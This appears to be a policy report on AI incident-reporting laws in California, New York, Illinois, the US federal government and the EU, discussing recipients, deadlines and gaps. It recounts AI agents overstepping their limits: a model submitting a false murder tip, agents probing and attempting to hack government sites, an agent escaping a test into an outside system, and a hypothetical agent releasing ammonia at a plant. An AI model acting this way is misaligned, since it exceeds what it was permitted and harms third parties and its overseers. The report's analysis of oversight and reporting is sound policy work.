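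British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in September 2026. The complaint alleges that the reviewers who read the chats concluded that the user posed a credible risk and recommended a referral, but that leaders declined (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*). OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). Altman has apologised for not alerting the police.

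Canada's federal Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to reduce harmful output and adopt crisis protocols for conversations about violence. The bill was not yet law when CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) described it in late September.

### Referrals since the shooting

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not name the countries or agencies involved, or say how many referrals led to an arrest. The Turkish version of a BBC report, *ChatGPT'ye oğlunu öldürmek istediğini söyledi ve tutuklandı*, describes a case from earlier in the year in which a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer had spent about two months telling ChatGPT of plans that police describe as a plot to kill his eight-year-old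 son. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities, and the Justice Ministry's cybercrime unit sent the file to the state police.

Officers arrested the farmer on 19 June, three days after the state police got the file. They believed he meant to kill the boy by the 20th. Each organization that passed on the warning had a contact at the next, but it still arrived with little time to spare.

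It is less certain whether the police stopped a murder. The farmer denies wanting to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before delays in the investigation led to his release under electronic monitoring. Prosecutors had not charged him when the BBC published its report.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented tasks and performed them on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips. The model filled in the form as though it were a witness who recalled seeing someone matching the description near the scene. Anthropic had told it never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of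 NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

The tip went to spam and never reached detectives. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and notified the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. The company and the police met the next day. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic was unaware of the tip for the first 72 days of that delay and took nine more to notify the police.

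SB 53 almost certainly did not require that call. The false tip injured no one and threatened no one's life, and Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model line, may fall below the computing threshold. If the event had been reportable, a report after nine days would have met California's current 15-day deadline but missed the 48-hour limit that the state's panel proposed in November.

Anthropic did not have to work out whom to tell, because the victim was a police department. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the company also briefed the White House on its incidents involving government agencies. The false tip ended up in a spam folder, and the police did not explain why. A company's genuine warning could end up there too if it were sent through a public web form.

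### Objections to a wider duty

The most obvious objection to extending California's duty to any user who seems dangerous is that companies would often be wrong. In *The chatbot murder guide* (Grenada Chronicle, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera), Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says that current models cannot reliably tell a hypothetical conversation from one that is likely to lead to harm. His examples are a writer working out a murder plot and a graduate student studying pathogens. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a user to San Francisco police after he allegedly claimed to have a gun and the company's chief executive "in his sights". He later told a newspaper that he had been joking, and police neither detained nor charged him. Reporting him seems reasonable even if he was joking, but a legal penalty for not reporting would push companies to report much weaker cases.

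Those reports would harm people who had done nothing wrong. OpenAI says it avoids over-enforcement because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and such referrals raise privacy concerns. Jenin Younes, a civil liberties lawyer, objects to forcing companies to build surveillance systems that they do not already have. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* adds that monitoring tools could flag minority groups more often because of bias in their training data, and that people might stop confiding in chatbots when they need help. It also cites Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, who says that therapists, whom the law requires to warn potential victims, have licences and training in assessing threats that AI companies lack.

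The agencies receiving the reports may not be ready for them either. Bruno (2026) argues in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* that a rule to report every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police. As an indication of the possible volume, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page shows that the company sent 126,597 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American non-profit that passes such reports from technology companies to police. That system has a single recipient with dedicated staff. It also deals largely with images, which software can often match against known material, whereas a threat of violence takes judgement to assess. A small-town police desk has neither the staff nor a standard way to read a chat log.

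These objections are much weaker against a narrower change. California could extend the 24-hour duty to imminent danger from the catastrophic risks that SB 53 already lists, even if no one has been hurt yet, and designate an office to take the calls. Larkfield would then have to call about the man in Ohio. Such cases should be rare enough for specialists to read each one, and a false alarm would be easier to justify when the alternative might be dozens of deaths.

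Threats by individuals, like the one in Tumbler Ridge, would still be left to the companies. Bruno objects that nobody outside a company can examine its private threshold. OpenAI has promised to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it has not committed to reporting referrals by country, and it will decide which findings are worth sharing.

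## Incident reports in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, but they give developers 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report one. They also chose different recipients, with New York sending reports to a new office inside its financial regulator and Illinois directing them to both its emergency agency and its attorney general.

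### New York's two versions

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it. She signed the rewritten text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The rewrite changed what developers must report and who receives the reports.

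In CounselStack's copy, the first version required a developer to disclose each "safety incident" to the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Safety incidents included known cases of "critical harm", the bill's term for a catastrophe, and some events that had not yet hurt anyone but showed an increased risk of such harm, such as theft of a model's weights or a model acting on its own without a user's request. The break-in at Hugging Face might well have qualified.

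The replacement, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same four categories as California's SB 53. Except when a model deceives its developer, an event counts only once it has done harm. New York therefore gave up the early warnings that the first version would have produced.

New York's incident reports now go to an office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the office replaced the attorney general to bring the law into line with California's. That accounts for dropping the attorney general, but New York's first version also sent reports to an emergency agency, as California's law does, so on this point the rewrite moved New York further from California.

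State officials' second reason was that DFS already had relevant strengths, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025). In the governor's announcement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, the department's acting head, Kaitlin Asrow, pointed to its rules on how financial companies use AI. Neither reason explains why the emergency services division should stop receiving the reports.

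### When New York's 72 hours start

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or within 72 hours of learning enough facts to support a reasonable belief that it did. The section does not specify which deadline applies when the two differ.

A company could argue that the 72 hours start only when its lawyers reach a conclusion. That reading would make the second trigger almost pointless, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* warns companies not to assume they can wait for final confirmation. It also advises them to record when staff learned each fact and who assessed it, since those records would decide any dispute about lateness. Even so, Hochul's announcement mentioned only the determination, the trigger that a company controls.

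### What the New York office can do

The office must review developers' reports and may pass them to "other governmental entities". This wording is broader than California's list and could cover a city police department, a federal agency or another state. It does not expressly authorize the office to send reports to victims or other companies, since they are not governmental entities. The office must also consider sending reports to the attorney general. Unlike Cal OES, the office has express authority to share the summaries that large developers file about catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

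New York's report has the same four items as California's, and a later amendment is optional. However, the state's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) can fix much of this without new legislation. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets DIGIT make rules, and lists information after an incident among the additional reporting it may consider. DIGIT could therefore require a second report once the developer knows the cause.

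DIGIT will also know whom to call at each large developer, because the New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026) requires these companies to file a disclosure statement and name three contacts who can take the state's questions. They must also share the cost of running DIGIT. DIGIT can fine developers $1,000 a day for faulty or missing disclosure statements, but only the attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The first version of the act allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The act doesn't let anyone order a developer to shut down a model, although Hochul has said the state could look into a "kill switch".

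### How ready the office is

DIGIT got its first full-time employee on 21 September 2026, just over three months before reports become compulsory. He is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DFS staff with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, more full-time staff were due within weeks or months, and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services was helping to implement the act. The division's involvement could restore some of the emergency contacts that the rewrite removed, but the act does not require DIGIT to send it anything.

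New York opened its registration portal in November, and large developers have until 1 January to register. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that do not register. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

New York has also set up a testing centre at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists from around the state, to help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. If an unreleased model escaped during testing, the centre could not rerun it to check the developer's account.

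The preparations made public so far cover registration and compliance. They do not include a desk staffed on nights and weekends, and the act does not require one.

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and presented it as part of a state-led substitute for federal rules, according to the Springfield Business Journal. The bill had passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House unanimously. WAND's *AI regulation* quotes Representative Daniel Didech as saying that its provisions "closely mirror what is already law in New York and California". Its definition of an incident does closely match those laws, but its deadline does not closely match California's.

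Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to report incidents to the state attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, a single agency. Both must review the report. The developer must report within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The deadline has no other trigger, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion.

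If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York has the same rule, and it kept California's ambiguity about whether a developer that has called the police must still file with the state. Illinois left out the wording that causes this ambiguity, so a developer there should expect to file with the state even after calling the police.

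Either recipient may send a report to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate State agencies". The list does not mention other states. Before sending a report, the recipient must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. Illinois allows developers to comply by following a federal reporting standard instead, if a suitable one ever exists. New York has a similar provision, but it requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. Illinois has no such requirement, so its emergency agency could stop receiving incident reports directly if Congress passed a reporting law.

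The act also requires the agency to publish a list of registered large developers, which should make it easier to tell who has reporting duties.

Illinois's incident reporting requirement appears to take effect at the start of 2027, the date The Paypers gives for the law as a whole. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read as delaying incident reports until 2028, but the act sets that date for safety frameworks and outside audits, not for these reports.

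### One ammonia leak, four offices

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, is based in San Francisco and sells access to its models in California, New York and Illinois. At 3 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, one of its agents gets out of a test and into the refrigeration controls of a frozen-food plant in Rockford, Illinois. It opens a valve, and the leaking ammonia puts two workers in hospital. The agent got in with a default password that the plant's refrigeration contractor also uses at plants in Syracuse, New York, and Fresno, California.

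At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, a Larkfield engineer matches the agent's logs to a complaint from the plant and shuts the agent down. The company decides that no imminent danger remains, so it does not apply the 24-hour rule. At 5 p.m. on Friday, its lawyers formally conclude that this was a critical safety incident.

The definition gives the same answer everywhere, because a loss of control caused bodily injury. The rest differs:

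| | Illinois | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Emergency agency and attorney general | DIGIT, in the financial regulator | Cal OES |
| Latest report | Saturday 6 March, 9 a.m. | The same, or Monday 8 March, 5 p.m., if the lawyers' conclusion starts the clock | Thursday 18 March |
| Governments it may tell | Federal government, appropriate state agencies | Any other governmental entity | Federal government, appropriate state agencies |
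| Must it tell the other two states? | No | No | No |

If Larkfield takes all the time the laws allow, Illinois will receive the first report and California, Larkfield's home state, the last. Illinois officials could call the plant on Saturday and learn about the password. They would then have good reason to warn Syracuse and Fresno, but the act doesn't require it. Cal OES might not hear about the incident until 12 days later, while the same password still worked in Fresno. New York's office has the clearest authority to tell California, but it isn't required to either.

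Larkfield's lawyers would probably write one report and file it in all three states by Saturday morning rather than stagger the filings, because the states ask for much the same information. The New York and Illinois deadlines would then get California its report sooner than its own law requires. Four offices would still receive the same short paragraph, which need not mention the password, and each might assume that another was calling the contractor.

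If the workers had left the building unhurt, Larkfield would not have had to report the leak in any of the three states. The first version of New York's law might still have required a report if the escape showed an increased risk of catastrophe.

### A financial regulator or an emergency agency

DFS is a reasonable place to put an office that has to question reluctant companies. The law firm Jones Walker points to DFS's reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement. DFS has required banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours since 2017, so its staff have experience reading hurried first reports and asking follow-up questions. If a rogue agent attacked a bank, DFS would already be that bank's supervisor.

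A financial regulator would be much less useful in the Rockford case. An emergency agency routinely deals with fire departments, hospitals and local officials, and is used to acting on incomplete information. A financial regulator would have to find those contacts, probably by calling the emergency agency. But an emergency agency has less experience investigating a company's internal controls, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand answers from a developer.

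Illinois sends the report to an emergency agency and the attorney general at the same time. This is the fastest of the three arrangements, since no official has to decide whether to tell the attorney general. It may also produce the least candid reports, because a developer must write its first account within three days for an office that can sue it, and its lawyers will draft the report with that in mind. In California and New York, the attorney general sees the report only if the first recipient passes it on, although a company would be unwise to assume that won't happen.

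### Experiment or scattered information

One argument for letting the states differ is that nobody yet knows how to run an incident reporting system. Three versions can show which deadline produces useful reports and which kind of office uses them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues hope that California's experience will provide evidence for federal policy, and New York and Illinois could add to that evidence. Illinois will test whether yearly outside audits reveal incidents that companies failed to report.

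The trouble with this argument is that the states have varied the wrong things. The threshold for reporting an incident is probably the most important choice in these laws, and all three set the same one. If developers file the same report everywhere at the same time, the different deadlines will not reveal much either. Comparisons will also be slow, because the first annual reports are due on 1 January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. All will contain anonymised totals, so a reader may be unable to tell whether three reported incidents were one event counted three times.

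Differing state rules on incident reporting seem to place little extra burden on companies, because a developer that meets Illinois' deadline will generally meet the other two. Burden is the usual complaint about differing rules. A White House official, defending the administration's efforts to override state AI laws, told Newsday that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation.

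A more serious problem is that each state could end up with different information about the incident, mostly because of what arrives after the first report. All three states accept reports from the public, so the Rockford plant might write to Illinois while an engineer at Larkfield contacts New York's whistleblower portal. Larkfield might also answer one office's questions and never send the answers to the others.

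The states could fix most of this by agreement, without waiting for Congress. A common form and a shared case number would let them match reports, and a list of duty officers would let one state warn another on a weekend. New York can already legally send its reports to Illinois and California. Those two states would probably need to amend their sharing clauses, or at least settle whether "appropriate" state agencies can include another state's.

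## The missing federal recipient in the United States

California and Illinois let their officials pass an incident report to "the federal government" but do not specify an agency. As of early December 2026, no agency is an obvious choice. No federal law requires a frontier developer to report an AI incident as such, and no federal office has a legal duty to receive such reports.

Some developers have older federal duties to report cyber incidents. According to Mondaq's guide for companies, *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, cleared defence contractors must report them to the Department of War within 72 hours, and listed companies have four days to file a disclosure with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Both rules concern attacks that compromise the company's own systems or data, so a company whose agent breaks into someone else's computers may not have to report it under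 either rule.

### The cyber incident law known as CIRCIA

Congress came closest to creating a general reporting duty with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022. Companies in critical sectors will have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that helps defend civilian networks.

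Nobody has to comply yet, because CISA's final rule has not taken effect. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then its own target of May 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). It also missed the September target and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The review was still under way on 11 November (MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026)). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

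CISA estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Information technology is one of those sectors, and the proposal generally covers any company in them that is too big to count as a small business. OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly be covered, unless CISA narrows the definition in response to complaints that it is too broad.

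The law's reporting requirement for covered companies fits AI incidents unevenly. The company must itself experience an incident that jeopardises its information or systems without lawful authority and does substantial damage. Theft of model weights would probably meet that test. The company would then have to report the theft to CISA within 72 hours, but it would not have to report it to California until someone is hurt.

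When an agent attacks an outside system, however, CIRCIA would put the duty to report on the victim rather than the developer. In the fictional case of Larkfield, a developer whose agent logged in to a water utility's pump controls, the utility would have to report the incident if the final rule covers it. But the utility knew nothing until an official called on Friday. Larkfield had known since Monday and would not have to report. The Ohio plot would not trigger the law because it involved no attack on a computer.

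CIRCIA is stronger than the state laws on what happens after a first report. Companies must send supplements as they learn more, and CISA can subpoena a company that does not answer its questions. The statute also bars the use of the reports as evidence in court, which should make companies more candid. According to Hunton, CISA is meant to use the reports to help victims quickly, spot trends across sectors and warn others.

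### Five bodies that might take the call

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models and writes guidance, but it has no power to give developers orders. Recent documents call it CAISSI because the Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence" and has renamed the centre to match.

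On 16 October the centre, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set. It also defines near misses. A control incident does not have to affect anyone outside the company (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). This definition is far wider than California's list, and the July break-in at Hugging Face would easily meet it.

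Companies can share these incidents with the NIST centre and with an NSA centre for AI security, while any legally required cyber report goes to CISA (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). The practices are written for the companies that run the agents. In a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that none of the outside organisations hit in 2026 was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but he is right about the document's audience, since it tells developers how to investigate and gives victims little guidance.

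**CISA** already takes voluntary reports from anyone through an online portal. In November it added more detailed questions, based on a standard catalogue of attack techniques, so that analysts can connect separate reports. It can warn potential targets, help victims and order federal civilian agencies to fix their own systems, but it has no such authority over AI developers. Its form suits reports of an agent breaking in to a server, but would be awkward for an incident like the one in Anthropic's tests between May and August, when a model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice version failed to load.

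CISA's draft national response plan (2024) divides the response to a cyber incident into four parts: helping the victim, led by CISA; pursuing the attacker, led by the FBI; supplying intelligence; and managing the effects on the affected organisation. The FBI can get warrants, seize servers and arrest people, which makes it the natural place to report a thief or a would-be bomber. If the attacker is the reporting company's own AI agent, there may be nobody to arrest, and the company may worry about becoming the suspect.

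That worry has grown since 5 November, when the Justice Department set up a task force to coordinate its civil and criminal enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Its stated targets are hostile states, international crime groups and fraudsters, including corporate fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

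**The Federal Trade Commission.** The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It can sue companies or order them to answer detailed questions, as it did in 2025 with seven companies that offer companion chatbots. It also has some experience receiving incident reports, because lenders and other financial firms outside the banking system must tell it about large data breaches. But these tools are suited to the months after an incident, and the FTC has no emergency staff who could help a utility cut off an intruder.

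In early October, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Within days it said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. At its first formal meeting it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process, according to Hoefer. Companies have good reasons to stay on good terms with the White House, but no statute backs the disclosure requirement, so a developer that didn't report an incident would break no reporting law. A later president could also dissolve the Force.

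The Force does have ties to several agencies. Its chair oversees the intelligence agencies, and the Justice Department's task force is the department's main link to the Force. If Michael's process produces a staffed telephone line, the Force could become the quickest way to warn several agencies at once.

The agreement that Trump signed with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia on 29 September does not supply the missing federal recipient. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and largely about internal and external auditors who assess safety, and mentions no commitment to report incidents to an agency. An auditor may discover an incident long after it ended, or not at all. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Richard Blumenthal,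 a Connecticut Democrat, said at a Senate hearing on 30 September that companies could simply stop being "morally bound" by the agreement.

### Agents on government websites

Four days before the Accord, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had visited government websites in ways it had not intended. The company said the agents had read public information from two SEC sites and the Census Bureau, and that it had found no use of SEC credentials, no access to private data and no changes to the SEC's systems (Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026)). Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian article that relays the BBC, says that agents used software developers' tools to get Census information and later posted SEC data on another website.

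OpenAI notified the affected organisations one at a time. By 25 September it had notified "dozens", including governments and universities, and expected to notify more during a review that would take months, according to Metz, Stone and Bleiberg, in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*. Sam Altman said the company was ranking cases by severity. The company let each organisation decide whether and when to go public, and several had asked for confidentiality. The press accounts give a date for the announcement but not for the visits or the individual notices, so outsiders cannot tell how long any agency waited to be notified.

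This was a reasonable way to treat the organisations, and probably better than a public list, but it informed the government poorly. The SEC and the Census Bureau could each learn only what had happened at their own agency. Federal civilian agencies must report cyber incidents under existing rules, but an agency that looked at visits to its public pages might sensibly conclude that it had nothing to report.

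Transluce, a private research lab, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a crude hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department said it had found no effect on its site or databases. Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at state government sites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York, though it could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI. Transluce reported its findings to OpenAI.

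No law required OpenAI to tell a federal office about any of this, and the three state laws would not have required a report either, since nobody was hurt. A single recipient would have been useful even though the harm was slight. Each visit looks like a nuisance on its own, but an analyst who had reports of all of them could have warned every agency what to look for in its logs.

### The November outages

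Technical failures on every weekday from Thursday 12 to Tuesday 17 November raised a question that the government struggled to answer convincingly. They included a nationwide halt to air traffic, a Microsoft outage that affected email, and problems at Apple, JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines and on the NSA's own network (The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026)).

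Officials told a House committee on 18 November that these were separate failures. Clayton attributed them to maintenance and technical changes, and the FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, said none showed any indication of malicious cyber activity (CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*). L.A. Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* reports that the transportation secretary traced the flight stoppage to newly installed routers in Arkansas and Texas, but said it was still unclear why they had malfunctioned. No evidence has emerged of an attack by an AI agent or anyone else.

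Many lawmakers wanted to see the evidence themselves. Dan Goldman, a New York Democrat, pressed Clayton on whether the NSA's trouble had come from inside or outside, and Clayton said there was no indication of outside attackers. Republicans, including Senator Rick Scott of Florida, asked for briefings. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, wanted a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official account and report by 1 December (The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026)). The Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said his department was arranging a call with industry. He suggested that companies might warn customers before large software updates, but he would not press them to do so.

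The officials may well have been right, but they had to call around to establish it. If every developer had been required to report a loss of control within a day or two, the officials could also have pointed to the absence of reports on 18 November as modest evidence that no developer knew of one. The evidence would have been only modest because companies can miss their own incidents for months, as Anthropic did with the false tip its model sent to Philadelphia police.

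CIRCIA would have been of limited help even if it had been in force. A botched router installation is not an intrusion, so a company that suffered an ordinary maintenance failure would have had no incident to report. Lawmakers wanted to know whether the failure was an intrusion or a maintenance error, but someone has to determine that before the law applies.

### The bills in Congress

Congress has several proposals before it. They differ most on where a report would go.

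| Bill | Recipient | Deadline | What the government could then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (Moran) | Commerce Department | 7 days from discovery | Tell congressional leaders of the gravest cases within 48 hours; share reports with intelligence agencies and police |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | DHS | 15 days | Order a slowdown or shutdown; fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |
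| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | None | None | Sue to block operators and developers whose agents commit hacking offences |

Representative Nathaniel Moran's reporting bill has the most useful definition of an incident. It covers theft of weights, attempts by a model to evade oversight or resist shutdown, and signs of dangerous capabilities, even if no harm has occurred (Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). Developers would send a first report and supplement it later. The reports would go to the Commerce Department, which is poorly suited to emergencies. It has the NIST centre's expertise but neither the FBI's agents nor CISA's contacts with utilities, so much would depend on how fast it passed reports on to those agencies.

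The Kill Switch Act has the strongest powers, but it would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it with Moran two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in began inside a test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

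A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to install reasonable safeguards on an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. As MeriTalk describes it, the bill creates no recipient for incident reports. On its own, it might make companies less willing to report.

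The main dispute over the remaining bill, the FRONTIER Act, is whether it should override state laws. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a version that would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas that include incident reporting. Trahan's outline of 19 November would override only state laws weaker than the act. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her version would expand incident reporting, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

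Delay helps Trahan, because Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets on 3 January. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Before January, Obernolte still hopes to pass a bill from the summer that would give the NIST centre a statutory basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). To enact a law in the new Congress, Democrats will still need Trump's signature or many Republican votes, because their 56 Senate seats are 11 short of the number needed to override a veto.

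In the meantime, House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They want it to act as a rapid-response body that uses members' contacts to assess the causes of an incident. A caucus can contact people quickly, but it has no legal power to make a company answer.

### How California could step aside

Under SB 53, as reproduced by CounselStack, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative standard for reporting critical safety incidents. The document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. If a developer declares that it will follow the federal standard, California treats it as compliant for as long as it does. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops being equivalent.

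As in Illinois, the federal standard does not have to require reports to the state. If Congress passed Moran's bill and Cal OES accepted it, a developer could report to Commerce within seven days without reporting to Cal OES. The deadline would be shorter and the list of incidents wider, but California might no longer receive reports from companies based in the state.

California could make a voluntary federal standard enforceable by designating a guidance document, because a developer that opted into the guidance and then failed to follow it would violate state law. October's practices only invite developers to share incidents with NIST and the NSA, so they probably would not qualify as they stand, but a revised version with a deadline might.

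### For and against a single federal desk

One argument for a single federal desk to receive incident reports is that most of the agencies that can act across state lines, such as the FBI, CISA and the intelligence services, are federal, and a developer in an emergency should not have to choose among them. Staff at a single desk could also notice when reports from two companies describe the same weakness. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect other governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders, and those governments would also benefit from knowing which American office to call. The federal government already runs such a desk for oil and chemical spills.

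Critics have reason to fear that AI companies would capture a federal recipient of incident reports. Trump sees the industry as driving the stock market and encourages it to police itself. Hawley, who often sides with him, rejects any role for AI companies in writing their own rules (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). Commerce, the recipient in Moran's bill, is under particular suspicion. The New York Times reported that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

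Secrecy is a separate danger. The Force's chair runs the intelligence community, the official designing its reporting process works at the Department of War, and one of the two centres receiving voluntary reports belongs to the NSA. Officials in these bodies are used to handling sensitive technical details, but also to classifying them. The states must at least give legislators an anonymised annual summary. At the Senate hearing, Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation group METR, asked for more public information about incidents. A desk that told the public nothing would leave people in much the same position as during the November outages.

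States could also lose leverage if a federal law replaced their reporting rules. An attorney general such as Rob Bonta might have to ask the federal government for information that companies now have to give a state office, and an administration that disliked his lawsuit against OpenAI might be slow to provide it.

Most of these objections are weaker against a desk that only routes reports. If the law required it to send each report to named agencies and affected states within hours, and to publish how many it had passed on and to whom, its staff would have few decisions for a company to influence. The desk would not resolve Hoefer's concern that a candid report is as useful to a prosecutor as to an engineer. Congress could address that much as it did in CIRCIA, by keeping the report out of court while leaving prosecutors free to gather the same facts elsewhere. The president could set up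 such a desk by executive order now, but fining a developer that did not report would require a statute.

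## The EU AI Office and where its incident reports go next

The European Union already has a single recipient for incident reports, which the United States lacks. Under the AI Act, a company that offers one of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises those models. The AI Office has more power over developers than any American state office that receives their reports. However, the Act barely covers what happens after a report arrives, so a warning about a hacked hospital could stay with officials who cannot help the hospital.

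### Article 55

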